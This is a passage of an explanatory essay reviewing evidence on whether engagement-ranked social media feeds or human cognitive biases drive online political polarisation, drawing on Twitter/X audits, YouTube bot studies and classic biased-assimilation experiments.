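# Do recommendation algorithms or cognitive biases drive online polarisation? The evidence and the competing explanations

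## What online polarisation means and why its causes are hard to separate

Online polarisation is political division among people who follow and argue about politics on the internet, above all on social media. Researchers have three competing explanations for it. The first is that recommendation algorithms, which pick posts to hold users' attention, end up showing them material that sets people against each other. The second is that people seek out and believe what suits them, and would do so with any feed or none. The third is that people befriend others like themselves and take on their group's loyalties and dislikes.

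These explanations are compatible, which is partly why they are hard to separate. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 studies and encountered all three: recommendation systems, the habits of individual users and the behaviour of groups. Platform operators and regulators need to answer a narrower question: how much would polarisation change if the software changed but the users did not? Answering it first requires a definition of polarisation.

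### Three outcomes that share a name

Issue polarisation means that opinions on policies or facts move further apart between groups, or towards the extremes. Researchers can measure it by surveying people about where they stand on a scale and calculating the distance between the parties' average answers. Those who work with social media records often have no survey data, so they infer users' leanings from behaviour, such as the slant of the news sites they link to, and calculate the distance between the average leanings of opposing communities. Hartmann and colleagues found this to be the most common measure in the work they reviewed, although what people share does not always reflect what they think.

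*Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review of the methods, defines affective polarisation by comparing partisans' liking for their own party with their dislike of the others. Two people who agree about taxes can still be highly polarised in this sense. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, which asks respondents to rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, reprints the question from the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters. Ratings above 50 mean that the respondent feels favourable and warm, ratings below 50 mean that the respondent does not, and 50 is neutral. The standard score is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other party. According to *Fear and Loathing in American Politics* (2024), the share of American partisans who gave the other party a 0 rose from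 8 per cent in 2000 to 21 per cent in 2016.

The thermometer is quick but crude. The wording that Fiorina reprints asks about political leaders and people in the news, while other versions ask about the parties, and a voter may dislike a party's leader but be civil to a colleague who votes for it. Campos and Federico (2026), in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, replace the single rating with nine questions that cover othering (treating opponents as alien), aversion and moralisation (treating the disagreement as one of good against bad). Timing also matters. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, researchers asked Twitter users how they felt about each political side straight after each post they read. This records immediate irritation, which may have faded by the time a survey asks about the parties in general some weeks later.

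A one-directional shift moves people's opinions towards the same side. It is persuasion, and it need not be polarisation. The invented figures below show how each outcome can occur without the others. Voters of a left-wing and a right-wing party place their views on taxation on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and rate both parties on the thermometer.

| | Left voters' position | Right voters' position | Distance | Own party | Other party | Difference |
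|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 7 | 4 | 75° | 40° | 35° |
| Issue polarisation only | 2 | 8 | 6 | 75° | 40° | 35° |
| Affective polarisation only | 3 | 7 | 4 | 75° | 25° | 50° |
| One-directional shift only | 4 | 8 | 4 | 75° | 40° | 35° |

In the last row, everybody has moved one point to the right, and the parties are exactly as far apart as before. If only the right-wing voters had moved, from 7 to 8, the distance would have grown to 5 and the country would have become more polarised. If only the left-wing voters had moved, from 3 to 4, the distance would have shrunk to 3. So evidence that an algorithm changed people's opinions is not enough to show that it increased the distance between them.

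Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that switching to the algorithmic feed on X, formerly Twitter, moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* adds that the effects on current policy issues were strong, while self-reported partisanship did not change. On the definitions above, this is primarily a shift in one direction, though a headline might call it polarisation.

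Studies use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers already vary. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, an experiment that lowers them by 2 degrees has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. That is below the usual benchmark for a small effect, which is about 0.2.

### How a feed is built

An unranked, or chronological, feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Researchers use it as the baseline for comparing other feeds. The large platforms mostly rank posts by engagement instead, meaning the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, describes much the same process on all the platforms it compared.

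The software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has engaged with before. For each post, a model then estimates the probability of each action the user might take. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that the model in effect works out how similar users behaved with similar posts, relying mainly on records of past behaviour. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total. It then makes a few adjustments, such as spacing out posts by the same author and inserting advertisements.

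When X (2026) released an updated version of the code for its "For You" feed in May 2026, the accompanying description listed fifteen predicted actions and this formula:

Score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative ones, which push a post down.

Suppose an algorithm is ranking two posts for a user. Post A is a sober explanation of a budget vote. In Post B, a politician from the other side jeers at the user's party. The weights and probabilities in this example are made up.

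| Action | Weight | Probability for post A | Probability for post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Repost | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Mute the author | −20 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Post A scores 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.22. Post B scores 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.47 and ranks first because of the 0.60 from replies, although the user is more than three times as likely to like post A. If an engineer cuts the weight on replies from 10 to 2, the scores become 0.14 for A and −0.01 for B, so A ranks first even though the user and the posts haven't changed.

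Real weights have been at least this lopsided. Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, and NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* cites one data scientist's reading of it, in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted as much as half a retweet. Those figures are now out of date. Platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out at the time, and the file had already changed once since its release. X's 2026 description shows which weights are positive and which are negative, but gives no numbers.

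People can engage with posts they neither agree with nor enjoy. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. X was more likely to amplify posts into the "For You" feed when they conflicted with a user's values than when they matched them. The values ranged from humility to hedonism, so the study did not directly count posts from the opposing party. Still, the finding fits poorly with the popular idea that feeds show users posts that affirm their views.

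### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

That popular picture goes by two names, "echo chamber" and "filter bubble", which people often use interchangeably. *Echo Chambers, Filter Bubbles, and Polarisation*, written by Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues for the Reuters Institute at Oxford in 2022, distinguishes them. It borrows an older definition of an echo chamber as an enclosed media space that can magnify the messages inside it and insulate them from rebuttal. This definition doesn't specify how people came to be there, so they may have chosen to be. A filter bubble, a term the activist Eli Pariser coined for his 2011 book, is an echo chamber produced mainly by ranking algorithms, through personalisation and without any active choice by the user.

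Algorithms are only one of the ways people end up in echo chambers, so proof of an echo chamber is not proof of a filter bubble. Ross Arguedas and colleagues also argue that data from a single platform cannot establish that an echo chamber exists. Someone whose Twitter feed is entirely partisan may watch the BBC every evening, in which case the feed magnifies partisan messages but does little to insulate that person from other views.

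Researchers still use the terms loosely. Hartmann and colleagues use "echo chamber" for both ideas, because the definitions are similar and Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who introduced the term, later included algorithms in his description of echo chambers. They also note a stricter definition from philosophy, in which members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders as sources. Such people could read the other side's posts all day and still be in an echo chamber, which no measure of exposure would detect.

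### Which came first

Suppose a survey finds that people with conservative feeds hold conservative opinions. The feed may have changed their opinions, or their opinions may have shaped the feed through years of clicks. It is also possible that a conservative family, town and circle of friends shaped both, and that neither had much effect on the other. All three explanations predict the same correlation.

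Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit more than one causal explanation. Recommendation makes the problem worse than usual because recommendations and user behaviour influence each other. Chaney (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, describes preferences as a confounding factor because they influence recommendations through past behaviour and also influence present behaviour directly. The platform then retrains its system on behaviour that earlier recommendations had already influenced. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the feedback loop that worries people most, in which users choose congenial items, the system narrows its recommendations to those topics, and the narrower selection shifts users' preferences further in the same direction.

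Tracking people over time is of limited help, because a change in someone's views can affect their feed before a survey records it. If a person becomes more partisan in February, their clicks could make their feed more partisan by March, while their survey answers might not show the change until the next questionnaire in June. The feed would then appear to have changed first.

The proposed causes also combine within the recommendation system. A user's network supplies many of the candidate posts, the user's biases help shape the click history, and the platform sets the weights used to rank posts. A one-sided feed may reflect all three. Hartmann and colleagues note that it is still unclear how selective exposure, the habit of choosing information one already agrees with, interacts with recommendation systems, because earlier studies have tended to examine one or the other.

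A comparison between a person's actual life online and the same person's life with a different feed would settle the matter. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) describe a test that compares a viewer who only ever clicks on recommendations with an otherwise identical viewer who ignores them all. If both end up with equally partisan viewing, the recommender has not added to the partisanship, however strong it is.

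### What each kind of study can show

Counting studies cannot replace that comparison. Of the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 76 supported the idea that social media contains echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. But the results depended heavily on the method. Studies that map who interacts with whom on a platform usually find like-minded clusters, while surveys of everything a person reads and watches tend not to. Because 85 of the studies analysed platform data and only ten were experiments, the majority result partly reflects which data were easy to get.

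Audits test the algorithm by itself. Researchers set up automated accounts, or have people follow a script, and record what the platform recommends. This can show that a given pattern of behaviour leads to a given kind of recommendation, but not how often real people behave that way or what they would have watched otherwise. Audits that use automated accounts also cannot measure changes in opinion.

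Browsing data have the opposite strengths. Volunteers let researchers log the pages they visit, often over many months, so researchers can study real choices and see whether someone's viewing grows more extreme. But as Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out, these logs show what people clicked on and omit what the platform offered that they didn't click. The logs also don't show what the same people would have watched without recommendations.

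Their own design combines the two methods. Four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from a real person's YouTube history, so that the recommender has the same record for each. One account then continues with the next 60 videos the person watched, while the other three choose from the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one in the sidebar. On average, the rule-following accounts' viewing ended up less partisan. This is close to the ideal comparison, but the person's real history also formed on a site full of recommendations, so the gap between the accounts is not a pure measure of taste. The design also does not measure opinion, only viewing.

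Randomised experiments give the clearest evidence of cause because they break the feedback loop between users and their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Because the assignment didn't depend on users' past clicks, politics or friends, any difference in opinion between the groups at the end, beyond what chance would produce, must have come from the feed.

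However, an experiment shows only the effects of what it varied, over the period it ran. In the main experiments of *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants chose five videos from recommendations that the researchers controlled and then answered a survey. The researchers acknowledge that this design doesn't capture the effects of long-term exposure or effects on any small group of unusually susceptible people. Effects that spread between users are harder to measure. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and ordinary users may learn to write more of them, so people with chronological feeds see angrier posts too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* calls these general equilibrium effects, and an experiment that changes some users' feeds on an otherwise unchanged platform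 will miss them.

Simulations can cover whole populations and long periods that experiments cannot, but the people in them are invented. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) mathematically models a single reader and a news aggregator. The reader has a confirmation bias, a preference for news that confirms the opinion already held. The aggregator is designed to maximise clicks, partly by exploring what the reader likes and partly by exploiting what it has found. In the model, personalised recommendations favour more extreme opinions, and the size of the effect depends on how effective the recommender is. The designer can reduce the impact on opinion by adjusting the amount of randomness in the recommendations, but this makes the recommender less effective. The model shows that a biased reader and a click-seeking recommender could together produce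 more extreme opinions. However, it assumes how strongly readers respond to what they read, so running it cannot test whether real readers respond that way.

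## The case that recommendation algorithms drive polarisation

People who blame recommendation algorithms for polarisation usually make one of two arguments. The older one is that personalisation hides opposing views from users. The newer one is that engagement-based ranking keeps showing users hostile posts, often by or about the other side, because people react to them. Both effects would leave the public more divided, but users would see too little of their opponents under the first and plenty of them, mostly at their worst, under the second.

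### Hidden opponents

Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* begins with his discovery that conservative friends' posts had vanished from his Facebook feed. Pariser is on the left but had deliberately befriended conservatives on the site. He had been clicking on his liberal friends' links more often, and the software had adjusted his feed in response. In another of his examples, two friends searched Google for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One got investment information and the other got news about the spill.

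Pariser knew that people have always preferred news that suits them, but he thought it was new that they could no longer see the selection and had never asked for it. Unlike somebody who buys a left-wing newspaper and knows its slant, somebody with a personalised feed sees no sign of what is missing and may take the feed for a fair picture of the world.

Cass Sunstein had been making a related argument since *Republic.com* (2001), before social media feeds existed. He worried about the "Daily Me", a newspaper that readers assemble for themselves from topics and opinions they already like. Sunstein argued that a democracy needs people to encounter things they would not have chosen and to share some experiences, and that newspapers and broadcasters used to provide both. Without them, like-minded people talk mainly to each other and tend to end up more extreme than they started. In 2001 readers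 did most of the filtering themselves. By *#Republic* (2017) Sunstein had added algorithms that filter for them, but his argument does not depend on them. Evidence that people are isolated would therefore support Sunstein whether or not it supported Pariser.

### Provocation

The newer argument starts from the fact that a ranking formula that adds up predicted replies counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Stanford HAI that people sometimes engage with posts out of agreement and sometimes out of anger, and that platforms wrongly treat both as a sign that they want more.

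The psychologist William Brady and colleagues give a fuller version of this argument. They argue that people are biased towards information that is moral or emotional, or that comes from prestigious people or their own group. This bias may have developed for good reasons, but software that maximises attention exploits it, so people misjudge one another and quarrel more. Users need not be isolated from the other side for this to happen, and seeing its posts all day could make them more hostile. Smitha Milli and colleagues set out to test this account in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

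### Whose posts Twitter amplified

The first large measurement came from inside Twitter. When the company introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They looked at posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, between April and August 2020, and calculated for each party:

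Amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the party's posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them − 1) × 100%

A score of 0 per cent means that ranking made no difference to a party's reach, and 100 per cent means that ranking doubled it. In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Germany, the seventh, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, with 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals. In Britain, the figures were 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour.

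However, when the researchers scored politicians individually, amplification had no significant association with party. Both results can hold because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees. Suppose a party has two politicians with separate audiences of 100 people, and ranking doubles each audience to 200. If the two new audiences don't overlap, the party's reach goes from 200 to 400, an amplification of 100 per cent. If they consist of the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200. So the right's advantage may have come from how audiences overlapped, and it does not show that the software favoured a typical right-wing politician over a typical left-wing one.

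Huszár and colleagues also found that ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones. This is evidence against the popular idea that algorithms favour extremists, but it is weaker evidence against the provocation argument, because politicians from moderate parties can also be provocative. For American news, the results depended on which of two media bias ratings the researchers used. With one of them, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones.

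These figures do not show whether ranking polarises people by hiding their opponents or by provoking them, because the researchers counted how many people saw a party's posts without reporting which side those people were on. Ranking could more than double the Canadian Conservatives' audience by reaching more conservatives, which would look like a filter bubble, or by reaching Liberals who will argue with them, which would look like provocation.

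### What ranking put in people's feeds

Milli and colleagues looked at individual feeds instead. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that saved the first ten posts the ranked feed would have shown them. The extension covered the page so that nobody saw the posts early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts, shuffled together. Some took part up to four times, giving 1,730 pairs of feeds.

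The advantage of this design is that each person serves as their own comparison. Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but that may be because people who like angry posts follow angry accounts. Here, both feeds belonged to the same person, who followed the same accounts in each.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
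| Political posts hostile to the author's opponents | 37% | 44% |
| Political posts that made readers feel worse about the other side | 34% | 38% |
| Political posts readers did not want | 16% | 22% |
| Right-leaning share of political posts, for left-leaning users | 8% | 16% |
| Left-leaning share of political posts, for right-leaning users | 21% | 21% |

Anger rose most, by 0.75 standard deviations among political posts. Partisanship and hostility each rose by 0.24 standard deviations across all posts. Because readers are not neutral judges of these qualities, the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts, and its labels showed changes in the same direction.

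The bottom two rows are hard to reconcile with a filter bubble. Ranking doubled the share of right-leaning posts that left-leaning users saw, and right-leaning users saw as many opposing posts as before. But ranking changed which opponents both groups saw. In the chronological feed, left-leaning users placed about a quarter of the right-leaning posts they saw on the far right, and right-leaning users placed about a fifth of the left-leaning posts they saw on the far left. In the ranked feed, both figures were close to two-fifths. Some of this increase may reflect annoyance, since people may call a post "far right" because it annoys them. Still, the results fit the provocation argument, which predicts that users will have plenty of contact with the most objectionable people on the other side.

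An audit in France gives the filter bubble hypothesis more support. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared the posts that appeared on 463 volunteers' screens with what the accounts they followed had published. For left and centre-left users, ranking raised the visibility of like-minded accounts by 21 per cent and cut that of right-leaning accounts by 31 per cent. The 33 centre-right users instead saw less from accounts close to their own views and 88 per cent more from accounts further to the right.

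The two audits conflict less than they appear to, because the French percentages cover only posts from accounts that people followed, while the American ranked feeds also included posts from strangers. Strangers wrote about 37 per cent of the posts in the French feeds, and for left-wing users far-right material was roughly four times as common among those posts as among posts from accounts they followed. Ranking could therefore have shown left-wing users fewer posts from the conservatives they followed while adding posts from more extreme conservatives they didn't follow.

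Bouchaud and colleagues also found that hostility of a more general kind was overrepresented in people's feeds. Insults, threats and obscenities made up only about 2 per cent of what the accounts people followed had posted, but their share of people's feeds was 49 per cent larger. Across the platform, such posts drew more than twice as many replies and likes per view as other posts.

Neither sample is typical. The French volunteers had heard about the project through newspapers, radio or advertisements and used Twitter on a desktop computer. More than three-quarters of the Americans leaned left.

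The American result also depends on what a chronological feed contains. Accounts that post often dominate it, and the most common in this sample were Reuters and the *New York Times*. Ranking pushed both down, so part of the rise in anger may come from replacing news headlines with posts by personalities. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones, where his posts took up about 8 per cent of the places. The newsletter Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had changed its code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the apparent effect of ranking by engagement was due to the owner's intervention.

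### What users said they wanted

Twitter's ranked feed did worse than its chronological feed at showing people political posts they wanted. Milli and colleagues asked users, for every post, whether they wanted to see posts like it. Users said yes to 56 per cent of political posts in the ranked feed and 60 per cent in the chronological feed, although the ranked feed did slightly better across all posts, with 65 per cent against 63. The gap for political posts is modest, and users wanted most of them in either feed. A defender of ranking could still argue that people simply like angry political posts, since Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. But the survey answers suggest that ranking gives people something other than what they would pick on reflection.

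The researchers then built a third feed from the same posts, taking the ten that each user most wanted and breaking ties at random. Hostility was 0.05 standard deviations higher in this feed than in the chronological feed, whereas Twitter's ranking had raised it by 0.24. For anger, the increases were 0.11 and 0.47.

However, most of this improvement came from showing readers fewer posts by their political opponents, which brought the new feed closer to Pariser's filter bubble. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on the other side. Their feelings about the other side were not significantly better than with Twitter's ranking.

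This may not be inevitable. Users said yes to nearly two-thirds of the posts, so many must have wanted more posts than the feed could hold. When the researchers broke ties between wanted posts in favour of those without hostility, hostility fell to 0.25 standard deviations below the chronological feed, and the reader's own side gained no extra prominence. The researchers also had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce.

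Asking about posts one at a time may also miss what people want from a feed as a whole. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts an ideal feed should prioritise, and they considered the balance of perspectives across the feed. Such a person could reject each opposing post when asked about it and still want a few in their feed.

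### Clashing values and the weight of replies

If ranking departs from what people want, some of the behaviour it relies on must be a poor guide to their preferences. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users mentioned earlier, suggests that replies are the problem. The researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on human judgements then scored the values that each post expressed. The researchers used these scores to estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

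For each person, the researchers ranked the 19 values by how much the person cared about them and by how strongly X promoted them, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. It is 1 when the rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The researchers made the same comparison for the accounts each person followed and the posts that person engaged with.

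| Match with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow, like and repost in line with their values, but what X promotes has a slight negative correlation with those values, at −0.15 overall. When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats, at −0.20, but just above zero for Republicans. So the mismatch is well supported for Democrats and doubtful for Republicans. Even for Democrats, the correlation is closer to zero than to −1. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar result from a different method. Users chose which values to rank by, and the resulting order had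 no correlation with the order of the engagement feed.

Replies are the only kind of engagement in the table that does not clearly follow people's values. They made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but X has given them far more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, the software counts the replies as interest, and it then shows them more such posts.

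The evidence for the loop is thin. The engagement data consist of 961 actions by 149 people, which implies about 65 replies. The French audit also fits poorly with a loop, because the posts with the very highest reply rates almost vanished from people's feeds. The mismatch could also have another explanation. X most strongly promoted the values of conformity to rules, security and tradition, and demoted caring and concern for nature. If it did this for everybody, and Democrats care less about tradition than Republicans do, Democrats would show a larger mismatch even if they never replied to anything. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that X might simply have more right-wing content, but declined to speculate further (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). The paper itself calls for a causal test.

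Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has given some support for the loop. In a post that 404 Media quotes, Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger. According to Bier, X made predicted replies to friends' posts count 15 times as much in July 2026, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but the admission about X's past was against the company's interest. The change also means that the 2024 findings may no longer describe X.

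### From amplified posts to changed minds

All of these studies record what a platform shows people. That exposure causes affective polarisation only if the posts change how readers feel about the other side and the change lasts.

Milli and colleagues found that posts in the ranked feed left readers feeling worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations, or 0.04 points on a scale from −2 to 2. This isn't comparable to an effect of 0.17 standard deviations on a feeling thermometer, because the standard deviation here measures how much users differ in their average reaction to their own chronological feeds. Those averages don't differ much, partly because non-political posts count as zero. The wording of the survey question may also have prompted negative answers. A Democrat who has just read about a Republican's misdeeds and is asked how the post makes them feel about the right will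 probably say "worse" without having changed their mind about anything.

The extra exposure is also smaller than the percentages for political posts suggest, because most posts aren't political. Across all posts, the share hostile to the author's opponents rose from 8.5 to 11.6 per cent. The researchers cite an estimate that people view about 30 posts in a session, so if the first ten posts are typical, ranking adds about one hostile post per visit. An audit at a single moment cannot show whether that hardens people over several years of daily visits or is soon forgotten.

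Comparing ranked and chronological feeds could also understate the effect of ranking. People tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, so years of ranking have also influenced which accounts appear in the chronological feed, and the comparison doesn't measure that influence.

These audits provide even less evidence about issue polarisation, since none of them measured anyone's position on a policy. If the right-wing advantage that Huszár and colleagues found persuaded people at all, it would most likely have shifted opinion in one direction. Gauthier and colleagues, who also found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023, did measure opinions and observed a shift of that kind.

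The provocation argument also relies heavily on cognitive bias. Ranking promotes hostile posts because users react to them, and the same formula would promote any other posts that drew the same reactions. The platform chooses which reactions to count and how heavily, and if Bier is right, changing one weight made a large difference while the users stayed the same. A better formula could ignore hasty reactions, but the bias also affects people's considered choices. When Milli and colleagues asked users to consider what they wanted to see, the users rejected posts from their opponents but kept posts attacking those opponents.

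## The case that cognitive bias drives polarisation

Researchers who see cognitive bias as the main cause of polarisation argue that people choose and weigh political information so unevenly that they would move apart even if every platform dropped its ranking software. Somebody who rejects posts by political opponents but accepts posts attacking them would probably treat newspaper articles the same way. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that involved no algorithm, and some of it is older than the web.

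### Choosing, judging and wanting

Suppose a platform showed every user the same ten posts about gun control, five for and five against, in random order. Users might read the five they agreed with and scroll past the others. This behaviour, called selective exposure, would make their reading one-sided even though their feeds were identical. Search engines allow more of it, because people can type in what they already believe. Selective exposure depends on choice, so it would have no effect if users had to read all ten posts.

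Users might also read all ten arguments and find the five they agree with more convincing, which psychologists call biased assimilation. Neither a neutral feed nor compulsory reading prevents it. After reading the same ten arguments, a supporter and an opponent of gun control could each conclude that their own side had five good arguments and the other side had five bad ones. The term "confirmation bias" usually covers both choosing what to read and judging it, which is one reason people confuse the two.

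Motivated reasoning is a possible cause of biased judgement. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) set out the theory most later researchers start from. It distinguishes the wish to be right from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. People with the second wish search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and do not notice that the search is one-sided. But they also want to feel objective, so they accept the conclusion only if they can build a case that might persuade a neutral observer.

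Of the ten neutral posts, a motivated reader should judge most harshly those that threaten something the reader cares about. A gun owner and a person without a gun who hold the same belief about guns and crime should therefore judge a post differently, whereas they should judge it alike if only their existing beliefs mattered. The best-known experiments do not make this comparison, and most of the later argument about them arises from that omission.

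### Two studies of the death penalty

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. The students saw each study's result first, then its method and some criticisms, and rated how well the study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. They also reported how much their own attitudes had changed.

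In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people. The table gives both sets of average ratings. A positive change in attitude is a move towards supporting the death penalty.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
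| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Self-reported change in attitude | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Both groups preferred the study that agreed with them, and the margins were similar 35 years apart. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation in a set of four studies, and the effect has held up better than most findings in this field.

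The bottom row is the famous result, since it seems to show that balanced evidence drives people further apart. It is also the weakest, because it relies on the students' own descriptions of how their views changed, and someone who has just spent a session defending a view may feel surer of it without having changed position. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's answers before and after the reading has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, are slightly less dismissive. They distinguish people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who start neutral and form a moderate opinion, and they describe the first kind of change as real but infrequent.

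The 1979 experiment also had no control group. Everybody read both studies, so nobody could tell what effect each one had on its own. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, both supporters and opponents shifted their views in the direction of the evidence.

The original data contain a hint of this. When the students had seen only a study's result, and not yet its method or the criticisms of it, both groups moved in the same direction. Supporters reported a change of 1.3 after the study that found deterrence and −0.7 after the one that did not, and opponents reported 0.4 and −0.9. The groups diverged only after they read the criticisms. Kunda takes this as a sign that people accept unwelcome evidence unless they can refute it. If that is right, a post with a long thread of objections under it may be easier to dismiss than the same post alone, however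 the feed is ranked.

### Gun control and affirmative action

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that earlier researchers had failed to find polarisation because their materials were too bland to make participants defensive. They therefore took their arguments from real campaign groups, including the National Rifle Association and the civil rights organisation NAACP. In two experiments, with 126 and 136 politics students, they told all the students to be even-handed because they would have to explain the issue to other students.

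Taber and Lodge studied how students choose what to read by showing each student 16 hidden arguments, labelled by source, and letting them open eight. The third of students who knew most about politics picked like-minded sources 70 to 75 per cent of the time. To study how students judge arguments, Taber and Lodge had them rate four for and four against. Students who knew little or did not much care mostly showed little or no bias, but those who knew a lot or felt strongly rated their own side's arguments higher. These students also spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on arguments they disagreed with. The thoughts that students wrote down in the second experiment explained the extra time. They had far more thoughts about the opposing arguments, and nearly all of those thoughts were hostile.

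Unlike the 1979 team, Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after with the same six questions. They then fitted a line predicting each student's later position from the earlier one. A slope of 1 means the distances between students stayed the same, and a higher slope means they grew. When the best-informed third of students rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27. Two such students who began 0.40 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 would be expected to finish about 0.51 apart.

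This is the best evidence from the founding experiments that biased processing goes with real issue polarisation, but it is not very strong. For gun control, the slopes for the best-informed third were 1.15 and 1.22, significant only at the 10 per cent level, and each estimate rests on about 40 students. Students who chose or rated arguments most one-sidedly became more extreme and the even-handed did not, as the theory predicts. But Taber and Lodge could not assign students to be biased, so the biased students may have been people whose opinions would have hardened anyway. The experiments also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without reading anything in between.

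Taber repeated the rating task in 2009 with Damon Cann and Simona Kucsova, this time using eight issues, and again found both the bias and the polarisation. A replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

### Does skill with numbers make it worse?

Taber and Lodge's informed students were more biased than the uninformed ones, which casts doubt on the hope that education will cure polarisation. The legal scholar Dan Kahan built a theory on this finding, arguing that beliefs about guns or the climate signal group membership. An individual's opinion has almost no effect on policy, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends, so people use whatever reasoning ability they have to protect the belief their group expects.

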